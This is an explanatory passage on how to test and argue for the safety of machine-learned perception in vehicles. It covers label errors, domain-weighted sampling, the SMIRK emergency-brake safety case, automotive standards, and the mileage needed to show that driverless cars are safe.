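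One possible explanation was that researchers had spent years tuning their models to the same test images. The team thought this unlikely, because models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, where their lead was usually larger. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that the models could not generalize to them as well.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the drop in accuracy to how Recht's team had matched the two test sets. The team had selected photographs according to how many workers recognised the object, but because only a few workers judged each photograph, some doubtful ones were included by chance. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points lost on average remained unexplained.

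Either way, a developer who used the first score to estimate the failure rate would have badly underestimated it. A model with 80% accuracy that loses 12 points makes 60% more errors, and one with 97% accuracy makes twice as many after losing only 3 points. The usual margin of error does not include this risk because it accounts for chance in drawing images from one source, not for a change of source. With the original set's 50,000 images, the 95% interval around a score of 80% extends only about 0.35 points either way. The models' ranking held up much better than their scores, so such a test is better for comparing models than for showing that a model meets a fixed limit on errors.

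### What faulty labels hide

The labels also limit what a test can show, since even experts sometimes struggle to get them right. Pei and colleagues give the example of security professionals, who often cannot tell whether a program is malicious without running it. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets, and that at least 6% were wrong in ImageNet's.

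Suppose a network has to choose between two answers and errs at a true rate e, while the labels are wrong at a rate q, and the two kinds of mistake are independent. The test then counts an error whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

measured error rate = e(1 − q) + (1 − e)q

If 3% of the labels are wrong, a perfect network has a measured error rate of 3%, and a network that errs once in 1,000 images has a measured rate of 3.09%. No practical test on those labels could distinguish them. People can recheck every image where the network's output differs from the label, which takes much less work than relabelling the whole set. But this misses images where both are wrong in the same way, which are likely if the network was trained on labels with the same mistakes.

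### Sampling in proportion to use

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, starts from a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%. Another tester, with 100 cats and 900 dogs, measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there is 90.7%, and both testers could have arrived at it by weighting their results:

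estimated error rate = Σ P(c) · k(c)/n(c)

Here P(c) is the share of condition c in actual use, n(c) is the number of tests in that condition, and k(c) is the number of errors in those tests. A developer can apply this formula to old test results if each test is labelled with its condition and every condition that matters has enough tests. If fog makes up 5% of use but only 10 of 1,000 test images, one more error in fog raises the estimate by half a percentage point. DeepEST makes a similar correction for individual images.

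For a car or a train, the hard part is finding P(c) for every combination of weather, road and traffic. Wiesbrock proposes describing the operational design domain as a tree of features, each divided into classes. The modeller states how common each class is, using sources such as weather records, and adds simple rules for how the features depend on one another. For example, snow falls only when it is cold, and high-speed railway lines have gentler curves than urban ones. An algorithm then calculates the probabilities of the combinations, and software can use them to generate random scenarios for a simulator. Ideally, the modeller keeps dividing classes until the system is equally likely to fail on any example within a class. Wiesbrock admits that this is hardly possible to do systematically with realistic resources.

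The model leads to a stopping rule. If the limit on the failure rate is p₀ and the developer expects the true rate p to be about half of that, the number of random tests needed is:

n ≥ (z₁√(p(1 − p)) + z₂√(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)²

The values z₁ and z₂ are set by the accepted risks of rejecting a good system and accepting a bad one. If both risks are 5%, each value is 1.645. A limit of 1% then requires about 3,130 tests, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires about 315,000. Unlike the zero-failure bound, this rule allows some errors. A system that fails in 0.5% of cases would fail about 16 of the 3,130 tests.

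An average can still hide a dangerous condition. Suppose a pedestrian detector may miss at most 1% of pedestrians, and 5% of its encounters with pedestrians happen in fog. It misses 0.5% of them on clear days and 8% in fog:

0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 8% = 0.875%

The detector passes, although in fog it misses eight times as many pedestrians as the limit allows.

The remedy is to apply the limit to each condition separately. Under the zero-failure bound, a limit of 1% requires at least 299 error-free tests per condition. A tester who samples at random would need about 6,000 images to get 299 with fog, but one who collects images for each condition separately needs only 299 of each and can weight the results afterwards. Wiesbrock similarly argues that the limit must hold for each group of people. In his example, a system roughly meets its overall limit even though it misses people with dark skin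 200 times as often as people with light skin.

Testers can always divide conditions further, for example into fog by day and fog at night, and each new condition needs its own 299 tests. Statistics alone cannot determine where to stop. The probabilities may also be wrong, and they matter most for rare conditions in which the system often fails. Random scenarios will never include a situation that the modeller left out. A research project has used a basic version of the model to produce simulated railway scenes, but Wiesbrock lists a thorough trial on a concrete AI test as the next step.

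### Why video frames are not separate trials

All these sample sizes assume independent tests, but successive frames of one video are not independent, and neither are the images of one sign in Pai's example.

In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) tested whether systems that detect cars with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, still met an error target when conditions changed. Each system combined four networks and rejected a detection if an uncertainty score, based on how much the networks agreed or how confident they were, exceeded a threshold. The target limited the average share of wrong detections among those the system accepted. Patel and Jung set the threshold in one condition, such as clear weather, and tested the system in another, such as rain.

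For a limit of 1%, Patel and Jung needed at least 299 error-free units to set the threshold and another 368 to test it. One of their datasets, nuScenes, has 6,019 validation frames, but these come from only 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each. When Patel and Jung counted every frame as a separate trial, 168 of their 240 comparisons were conclusive. When they counted each continuous recording as one trial, only 5 were, all at a much looser limit of 10%.

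The truth may lie somewhere between these two counts. A standard approximation from survey statistics gives the number of independent trials that n frames are worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of frames per scene, about 40, and ρ is the correlation between frames of the same scene. The 6,019 frames are equivalent to 6,019 independent trials if ρ is 0, about 680 if it is 0.2, about 290 if it is 0.5, and only 150 if it is 1. Patel and Jung leave measuring this dependence to future work and treat the recorded sequence as the unit until someone shows that the frames are independent. The scenes may also overlap, since some come from the same drive.

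A 1% limit would require 667 scenes, which add up to less than four hours of recording. The effort goes into finding 667 separate occasions in each condition and labelling about 27,000 frames. The nuScenes validation set has only 24 daytime scenes with rain.

Patel and Jung counted by frames, which overstates the evidence. They found that a threshold chosen to keep wrong detections below 10% in clear weather allowed about 17% in rain. Thresholds that still met the 1% limit in a new condition kept at most 29% of the correct detections. A detector can meet a limit on false alarms by reporting almost nothing, so Patel and Jung call for a second limit, on missed objects. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been real cars that the annotators overlooked, and nobody has measured how many.

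### Stored images and simulated driving

Even a perfectly sampled set of stored images does not test the consequences of a network's outputs. A steering error that leaves a car pointing half a degree away from the direction of the lane is small on a single image, but after 100 metres it puts the car almost 90 centimetres off course. An offline test misses this drift because the next stored image comes from a human driver who stayed in the lane. In an online test, the network steers a simulated car, so each output affects the next image.

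Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2020) compared offline and online tests of steering networks in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*. Large errors in the offline tests always led to serious safety violations online, but the online tests revealed many violations that the offline tests missed. An offline test can therefore give good grounds for rejecting such a network but much weaker grounds for accepting it. In a 2021 follow-up, the group looked for situations in which offline results were reliable enough to replace some of the online tests and found none.

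In the 2020 study, the networks' errors on simulated images were similar to their errors on real ones, which is some reassurance about the realism of simulators, but the study covered only steering. Simulation is also slow. Briand's group has tried to speed up testing with surrogate models, which imitate the simulator roughly but run much faster, so they can help pick out the scenarios worth simulating in full.

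An online test makes it easier to decide what counts as one trial. Each run is a complete scenario that ends with the car either meeting or breaching its safety requirement. If the tester draws the scenarios at random, the runs are independent, however many frames each contains. If each run takes five minutes, one computer could complete the 2,995 failure-free runs needed to support a limit of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate in about ten days.

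## A pedestrian-detecting emergency brake and its safety case

To judge safety from a measured error rate, engineers need to connect it to the harm that the errors could do. They do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete safety case for the learned component of SMIRK, an emergency brake that they built for a driving simulator. They believe it was the first fully open safety case for such a component. They also released the code and 185 GB of data, so anyone can follow the argument from hazard to test result. They warn against ever installing SMIRK in a real car.

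### How SMIRK triggers the brakes

SMIRK has a deliberately small operational design domain. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road with clear markings, in clear daytime weather and with no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h. Even for these ideal conditions, the safety case needed 34 documents, data sets and other items of evidence.

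A radar detects objects ahead, and the software calculates how soon the car would hit each one. If the time is less than four seconds, a neural network called YOLOv5 checks the latest camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a runtime monitor checks whether the object resembles those in the training data. SMIRK brakes only if the monitor accepts the object and the detection passes a few simple plausibility checks, such as one that rejects pedestrians in mid-air.

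The main part of the monitor is a second neural network, an autoencoder. It compresses the part of the image around the detected object into 1,024 numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. Autoencoders rebuild unfamiliar images badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests that the object is unlike anything in the training data. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the monitor rejects the detection and leaves the braking to the driver. Once the monitor has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting it, whatever later images show. The researchers switched the monitor off for objects closer than 10 metres, because at that range it could not reliably tell people from cylinders.

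### From two hazards to a set of limits

At a workshop, the project's partners identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could easily be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the researchers call ghost braking. This could be fatal too, and the driver can do almost nothing about it. Under the system safety requirement, which covers both hazards, SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

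No learned component can satisfy an absolute "if and only if", so the researchers translated it into measurable limits. They adapted most of these from a system for detecting pedestrians at crossings, which Gauerhof, Hawkins and Picardi (2020) described in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*. The main limits are:

- The component must identify pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%.
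- It must miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- It must make no more than one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres.
- In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it must miss a pedestrian in no more than one image.

Two further limits concern the accuracy of the pedestrian's position and the speed of processing.

The distances have a physical basis, since a car at 70 km/h covers about 78 metres in four seconds, but the percentages have none. The 93% comes from the guidance that Borg and colleagues followed, where it is only an example of what a performance requirement looks like. They checked that SMIRK could reach 93%, which shows that the requirement is achievable but not that it is strict enough.

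SMIRK's limits on misses and false detections apply to single images, so they don't determine which hazard is more likely during a whole approach. That also depends on how errors cluster. Per image, the limit on false detections is 70 times stricter, which would make sense if ghost braking is harder for the driver to correct. But SMIRK processes at least ten images a second, or about 40 during a four-second approach. If errors in successive images were independent, a component exactly at both limits would almost never miss a pedestrian in all 40 images, but it would make at least one false detection in about 4% of approaches to other objects. If each error instead persisted through the whole approach, the component would miss 7% of pedestrians and make false detections in only 0.1% of approaches to other objects.

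### The six stages of AMLAS

Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS, guidance by Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York. It divides the work into six stages, each ending with a written argument supported by evidence. Developers go back to an earlier stage if a later one exposes a problem.

1. Engineers define what the learned component must do for the whole system to be safe, taking into account any backup from other components or people. For SMIRK, this meant preventing both missed pedestrians and ghost braking.
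2. They turn those duties into measurable requirements and check that the requirements still express the original intent. SMIRK's project partners did this in a formal review of the documents.
3. They specify and collect data that is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. They split it into development data, internal test data for the developers and verification data that the developers never see.
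4. They train the model, record the reasons for their choices and check it on the internal test data.
5. People who did not develop the model test it on the verification data or prove properties of it mathematically. A separate company led this work for SMIRK.
6. Engineers install the model in the system, test the two together in realistic scenarios and plan for the errors they expect in use.

AMLAS requires developers to justify each step, but it takes the acceptable level of risk as an input. According to Hawkins and colleagues, that level can come from an existing system's performance, existing standards, or the opinions of experts, users and other stakeholders. They add that society has often left such thresholds to the judgement of an accountable person, such as a driver or a doctor. When a learned component takes over the task, its designers have to interpret the threshold in advance.

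Many smaller judgements also affect the results. For example, SMIRK's network draws a box around each pedestrian, and the researchers had to decide how closely that box must match the correct one. They measured the match by dividing the area where the two boxes overlap by the total area they cover together, and set the minimum at 0.5 after a team discussion. A detection below that minimum counts as false even if there is a pedestrian in the box.

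AMLAS has also been used in healthcare and aerospace, as Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi (2025) discuss in *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems*.

### What the tests found

The verification data consisted of 208,884 simulated images. They showed three human figures that were not in the training data (a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker) as well as cubes and pyramids.

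| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone exceeded the limit on false detections, although the researchers had tuned it to meet that limit on their development data. The only non-pedestrian objects in the development data were cylinders, so the cubes and pyramids were new to the network. The monitor rejected all of these shapes and brought the false detections well below the limit. But it also rejected many real people, and the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927.

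Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met all its requirements, but they compared the last result in the table with a limit of 3%. Their written requirement of 99% allows only 1%. SMIRK fails the written requirement with the monitor on, and makes too many false detections with it off.

The researchers also divided the verification data into slices to look for weaknesses that an average could hide. The slices covered near and distant pedestrians, running and walking ones, men, women, children and people partly outside the picture. These are the miss rates for some of them, at all distances:

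| Slice | Network alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Men | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| Children | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Running pedestrians | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| People at the edge of the picture | 16.0% | 21.9% |

Most of the missed children were more than 80 metres away, where the requirements do not apply. Borg and colleagues examined the children separately and found that the component missed only 0.81% of them within 50 metres. They did not examine the men separately, who account for 92% of the extra misses that the monitor caused.

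All the "men" in the verification data were the same construction worker. Of the 2,927 misses within 50 metres, 249 were of the child and at most 87 were of the woman, so at least 2,591 were of the worker. The child, the woman and the worker went through the same scenarios, so each should appear in about 29,000 of the 87,012 pedestrian images at that range. SMIRK therefore missed the worker in about 9% of his images, above the 7% limit. The likely reason is his work clothes, since the training data contained only people in casual or business clothes. On the internal test data, which showed a man and a woman in similarly ordinary clothes, the monitor had raised the number of misses within 50 metres only from 173 to 193.

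This is a good argument for keeping separate verification data. It also shows that a large number of images can contain little variety. All the pedestrian images came from three figures in 1,848 scripted scenarios, so they cannot show how the component would respond to a fourth person.

The group then tested the whole system in the simulator. Six variables, such as the pedestrian's speed and the car's speed, gave 2,430 possible combinations. The researchers chose 25 that together covered every pair of settings, and added 13 scenarios with objects instead of pedestrians. SMIRK braked for all 25 pedestrians and none of the objects, but it still hit two of the pedestrians. Both of those runs counted as passes because the test only required SMIRK to brake.

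In one of these collisions, a woman 20 metres ahead ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and the car hit her at 15.99 m/s. If the car had braked from the start at 8 m/s², a typical rate for hard braking on a dry road, it would have slowed to about 3.4 m/s by the time it reached her. The researchers recorded no delay between the radar's warning and the braking, but this measurement would not show whether the warning itself came late.

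The simulator runs did not expose the problem with the construction worker either. He appeared in eight runs (four scenarios, repeated with small random changes), and SMIRK braked every time. But if SMIRK had an independent 9% chance of missing him in each run, it would still pass all eight about 47% of the time. Passing 25 randomly chosen runs would only support a claim that the failure rate is below about 11%.

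### Can the system be safer than its model?

Engineers often answer doubts about learned components by pointing out that other parts of the system can catch their errors. SMIRK's monitor caught false detections, but it also made the system miss more pedestrians, because the radar, the network and the monitor can each prevent SMIRK from braking.

The opposite design would let either of two detection channels trigger the brakes. Suppose each channel misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same pedestrian with probability:

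0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

That is one in a million. However, using two channels increases ghost braking. If each channel triggers it in 1 approach in 1,000, the two together trigger it in about 1 in 500.

Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's misses have a shared cause, such as low sun or a parked van that hides the pedestrian from both. This cause defeats both channels in 1 encounter in 10,000. The remaining misses, 9 in 10,000 for each channel, are still independent:

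0.0001 + 0.0009 × 0.0009 ≈ 0.000101

The system now misses about 1 pedestrian in 10,000, which is 100 times as many as if the channels failed fully independently. Almost all of these misses come from the shared cause, so making the channels more accurate in other situations would hardly help.

It is tempting to assume that the two channels fail independently because this saves so much testing. Supporting the limit for one channel takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss, while directly testing a one-in-a-million limit for the pair takes about 3 million.

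Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, which cast doubt on redundant flight software, shows how large the error can be. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs were good, and six of them never failed in a million tests. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times as many as independence would predict, and on some inputs eight failed at once. Using several versions can still reduce failures, but by much less than multiplying their failure rates suggests.

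The experiment compared programs written from one specification, so it did not measure how often a camera and a radar fail together. These sensors work on different physical principles, which should make some of their errors independent. Two networks trained on the same images are more like the students' programs, because gaps in the data affect both. SMIRK's network and monitor learned from the same three human figures. They did not fail together on the construction worker, since the network usually recognised him and the monitor rejected him, but in SMIRK's design an error by either one was enough to prevent braking.

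A developer who relies on redundancy therefore needs evidence about joint failures. Testing both channels in fog, glare and other conditions likely to affect both can expose shared weaknesses, but it doesn't show how often those weaknesses will cause failures in use.

### What the standards require

Four documents cover most of this ground for road vehicles, and none of them sets a numerical pass mark for a learned component.

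ISO 26262, whose second edition appeared in 2018, covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the relevant situation occurs and how well the driver can control it, and the rating determines how rigorous the development must be. The standard sets numerical targets for random hardware faults, such as fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours at the strictest level. For software, it prescribes design and testing methods instead, much as DO-178C does for aircraft.

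A pedestrian detector can be dangerous even when nothing in it has broken, because its design or its perception is not good enough. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this kind of hazard. It requires developers to look for the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, test the hazardous scenarios they know about and search for unknown ones. They must also show that the remaining risk is acceptable, but they choose and justify the acceptance criterion themselves.

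ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both approaches to AI in vehicles. It requires developers to derive safety requirements for the AI component, manage its data, test it, monitor it after release and present the evidence in an assurance argument. The process is similar to AMLAS, and developers again have to supply the target values.

UL 4600, whose third edition dates from 2023, applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it would not cover a driver aid like SMIRK. It requires a safety case that an independent assessor has reviewed, and it gives a long list of hazards and design questions that the case must address. Manufacturers must also choose measurable indicators of whether the case's assumptions hold in use, and keep tracking them.

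ISO and IEC have another project, TS 22440, that is not specific to cars. It builds on a 2024 technical report about AI in safety functions and is meant to turn that report's general guidance into requirements, with separate parts for guidance and worked examples.

Leaving the numbers out makes sense because the same miss rate per image can be harmless in one system and disastrous in another. But it also lets a developer choose a limit that the model already meets. An assessor should therefore ask where each limit came from before asking whether the model met it.

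### Objections to safety cases

Some laws now require safety cases, and AI companies have begun to write them for general-purpose models, so the weaknesses of safety cases matter beyond cars. Nancy Leveson, one of the two researchers behind the 1986 experiment, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. She recommended trying to show that the system is unsafe.

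In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) concluded that the aircraft's safety case, completed in 2005, had been the best opportunity to catch the design flaws behind the fire. The people who prepared it had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because of its 30-year record, and had treated the work as paperwork.

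Nobody's life depends on SMIRK, but its safety case has some of the same weaknesses. The reviewers of its requirements came from the organisations that built it, and three of the paper's authors decided in an online meeting that it had passed its two main safety tests. The published tables show both the mismatch between the 1% and 3% limits and the failures on the construction worker, but the conclusion mentions neither. However, outsiders can find these problems only because the group published so much.

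One reply is to build the search for problems into the argument. In eliminative argumentation, a method from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, engineers list the reasons why each claim might be false and gain confidence by ruling them out. In Assurance 2.0, by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, engineers must also record such doubts, called defeaters, and explain how they resolved each one. For SMIRK, an obvious defeater would be that the monitor might reject people in unfamiliar clothes. Someone still has to think of the defeaters, so these methods work best if that person has no stake in the system's approval.

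Another complaint is that a safety case usually doesn't measure how confident anyone should be in its conclusion. This matters because small doubts add up. If an argument depends on ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%.

Doubt about the argument can also outweigh the failure rate it supports. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that a system fails at most once in 1,000 demands. In the worst case, if the argument is wrong, the system fails every time:

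P(failure) ≤ 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.011

The assessor can then rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 90. Bloomfield, Bev Littlewood and David Wright used this kind of reasoning in 2007 to show why a claim needs a stated level of confidence. This worst-case figure is very pessimistic, but justifying a lower one requires some evidence about how badly the system would perform if the argument were wrong.

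Trustworthy values for such calculations are hard to find. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed the proposed methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments. They found little evidence that the methods work in practice and showed that the methods can give implausible results. The calculation makes an assessor's 95% look like a measurement even though it may be a guess.

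A more modest approach is to quantify only the parts of the argument that rest on counts. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operational design domain into situations, such as fog at dawn or dusk, and keep a separate record for each. If a component has succeeded r times and failed s times in a situation, their standard settings give:

expected success rate = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

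uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

When there are no failures, the first formula is the same as the one Littlewood and Strigini used to predict whether a development method's next product would meet its requirement. The uncertainty is 1 when there is no data and falls as observations accumulate. CUBICS then combines the situations according to how often each is likely to occur and includes their uncertainty in the overall result.

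Herd and colleagues tested the method on a network that detects people in real driving images. Overall, the network found 16,101 people and missed 8,549, a success rate of 65%. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found only 5 of 22. The formulas give an expected success rate of 25% there and an uncertainty of 0.083, about a thousand times the uncertainty for the pooled data. The sample is small, but a standard 95% interval for 5 out of 22 runs from about 8% to 45%, so the network probably does perform worse in these conditions.

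CUBICS estimated the overall success rate at 65%, the same as simple pooling, but with about 21 times the uncertainty. This is a reason not to rely on an average, but the method has limits. It treats each person as a separate trial, although several people in one foggy image may be hard to see for the same reason. It also finds weaknesses only in the situations that engineers have defined. Applied to SMIRK, it would have exposed the problem with the construction worker only if someone had thought to separate the results by clothing. Finally, it estimates how well a component performs, but people must still decide how well it needs to perform.

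According to the National Academies committee, learned components are hard to make safe partly because machine learning researchers mostly try to improve average performance on shared test datasets, while safety engineers worry about rare failures that do serious harm. The committee called for research that brings the two fields together, including better ways for a system to recognise unfamiliar inputs and respond safely. SMIRK's monitor, which had this task, treated a man in work clothes as something other than a pedestrian.

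## Driverless cars and the miles needed to show they are safe

SMIRK's designers could count on a driver to brake if the system missed a pedestrian. A driverless car has no such backup, so developers and regulators usually compare it with the human driver it replaces. Human drivers kill many people in total, but so few per mile that the comparison is hard to make by testing.

### RAND's three questions

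In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. They took their benchmarks from 2013, when 32,719 people died on US roads in nearly 3 trillion miles of driving. The benchmark rates per 100 million miles were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes.

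They first asked how many miles without a death would show that the cars' death rate is no higher than the human rate. The zero-failure bound gives 275 million miles at 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

Even a safe fleet will eventually kill someone, so they also asked how far it must drive to measure its death rate to within 20%. The precision depends on how many deaths the testers count. At 95% confidence, the testers need (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 deaths. If the fleet killed people at the same rate as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, which the fleet would need 400 years to drive.

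The third question was how far a fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers must drive to show that it is safer. After 5 billion miles, it would have an even chance of a statistically significant result. For an 80% chance, it would have to drive 11 billion miles, or 215 billion if it were only 5% safer.

| What the test must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
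| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no events in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A 20% improvement on the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Testing against a weaker criterion would take fewer miles. Suppose regulators accept a car up to 20% worse than human drivers, and the car is actually 20% better. The gap between the true rate and the limit is then twice as wide, which cuts the 11 billion miles to a quarter, or about 2.8 billion.

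The human death rate used as a benchmark is also uncertain. The US rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that matches today's drivers may not match those on the road when the test ends. The average includes motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile. Excluding them would make the benchmark stricter and the test longer.

One reply is to count crashes instead of deaths. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, read from RAND's graph that about a million crash-free miles would be enough, which 100 cars could drive in a year. He argued that seat belts and airbags would still keep most crashes from becoming fatal. Thomas (2016), replying in the same thread, added that the cars must meet the same range of conditions as human drivers, and equally often, so a million miles on sunny suburban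 roads would not be enough.

Crash counts are also a reliable measure of safety only if driverless cars crash in roughly the same ways as people. Human drivers cause about one death per 174 reported crashes. If driverless cars had half as many crashes but each was three times as likely to kill, they would cause 50% more deaths. This could happen if the cars tend to hit pedestrians they have not detected, since they would not slow down first and their airbags would not protect the pedestrians.

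### When the test fleet has failures

The zero-failure bound no longer applies once someone dies in the test, but testers can extend it. If a fleet drives n miles at a death rate of λ per mile, the expected number of deaths is μ = λn. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count around that expectation. To support a limit at 95% confidence after k deaths, the testers need enough miles that a fleet exactly at the limit would have k or fewer deaths only 5% of the time:

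e^(−μ) · (1 + μ + μ²/2! + … + μᵏ/k!) = 0.05

With no deaths, the solution is μ = 2.996, the "about three" of the zero-failure bound. Dividing each solution by the human death rate gives the required miles:

| Deaths in the test | Expected deaths at the limit | Miles needed | Years for RAND's fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.996 | 275 million | 12.5 |
| 1 | 4.744 | 435 million | 20 |
| 2 | 6.296 | 578 million | 26 |
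| 10 | 16.96 | 1.56 billion | 71 |

The first death adds 160 million miles to the required distance, and the second adds another 142 million. A fleet that passes with two deaths has caused about a third as many as human drivers would be expected to cause over the same distance. A fleet that is truly twice as safe as human drivers has only a 22% chance of driving the first 275 million miles without a death.

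The testers have to choose the permitted number of deaths in advance. If they plan for none but extend the test to 435 million miles after one death and to 578 million after a second, a fleet exactly at the limit has three chances to pass, and its overall chance of passing rises from 5% to about 9%. The calculation also assumes that deaths occur independently. One crash can kill several people, so the calculation suits fatal crashes better than deaths.

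Google's test cars drove too few miles to show even how their crash rate compared with that of human drivers. Between 2009 and 2015 they drove about 1.3 million miles and had 11 crashes, four of them serious enough to require a report to the state. The Poisson limit for four events is 9.15, so the record could rule out only rates above about 700 such crashes per 100 million miles, nearly four times the human rate for reported crashes. The cars may have been much safer than that, and other drivers may have caused the crashes.

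### Counting evidence from before the road test

RAND's calculation leaves out everything engineers know about a car before it goes on the road. Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge, but it normally requires a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Hardly anyone could justify so much detail, and when a test produces few or no failures, the invented details can determine the result.

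*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) avoids this with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what the earlier evidence supports, then chooses, from the priors that fit those statements, the one that gives the least confidence in safety after the test.

In their main example, the company aims to build a car 100 times safer than human drivers, with a death rate of ε = 1.09 per 10 billion miles. The assessor makes two statements:

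- There is a 90% chance that the car meets this goal.
- The death rate cannot be below one in 10¹⁵ miles, because even a car with perfect software can have a tyre or engine fail.

Many priors fit these statements. If the test then produces no deaths, the least favourable prior puts the 90% exactly at the goal and the other 10% just above the human rate, p. A much more dangerous car would probably kill someone during the test, but one barely over the limit is hard to tell from a safe one. After n miles without a death, Bayes' rule gives:

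P(at least as safe as human drivers) = 0.9e^(−εn) / (0.9e^(−εn) + 0.1e^(−pn))

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives:

n = ln(19 × 0.1/0.9) / (p − ε) ≈ 69 million miles

To see why so few miles are enough, imagine 1,000 car designs, of which 900 meet the goal and 100 are slightly more dangerous than human drivers. After 69 million miles each, about 893 of the good designs and 47 of the bad ones would have no deaths. So 95% of the 940 designs with no deaths would be good.

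The comparison with RAND's 275 million miles needs care. RAND's 95% is an ordinary confidence level, while the Bayesian 95% is the probability that this car is at least as safe as human drivers, and 90 points of it were there before the test. The required distance depends heavily on that starting point:

| Confidence in the goal before the test | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
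| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who is already 95% confident that a driverless car is safe does not need a road test, while one who starts at 50% needs about as many miles as RAND requires.

By Zhao and colleagues' formula, one death during the test raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, more than three times what the Poisson limit requires after one death. The increase is so large because the least favourable prior now puts the good designs at the lowest permitted rate, one death in 10¹⁵ miles. A death during the test would be almost impossible at that rate, so it counts as very strong evidence that the car is one of the bad designs. If the lowest permitted rate were one in a trillion instead, the required distance would be about 920 million miles. The choice of lowest rate hardly mattered before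 the death, and no one can check it by measurement because the rates are too low.

### How well founded is the 90%?

Zhao and colleagues suggest starting from the fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks and later proved to be free of safety faults. For a goal of one death in about 9 billion miles, no such record exists. By the zero-failure bound, confirming that one earlier design had met the goal would take about 27 billion miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that assessors can reasonably defend beliefs of this form, but not necessarily for a goal this strict.

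The strict goal is not essential, however. By the same formula, showing with 90% confidence that the car is 10 times safer than human drivers takes 76 million miles, and showing that it is twice as safe takes 137 million. These claims are easier to defend, although the driving history behind them would still have to cover hundreds of millions or billions of miles for each design.

The car's architecture may also provide grounds for trust. If a simple safety system can always bring the car to a safe stop, engineers may be able to verify that system by conventional means, whatever the neural networks do. In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) explain why this is difficult for cars. A good runtime monitor must be simple enough to verify, step in whenever there is real danger and not brake unnecessarily. The last two requirements call for good perception, which usually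 means a complex learned component. In snow, for example, a simple monitor that reads laser reflections would either brake for snowflakes or risk ignoring a motorcycle.

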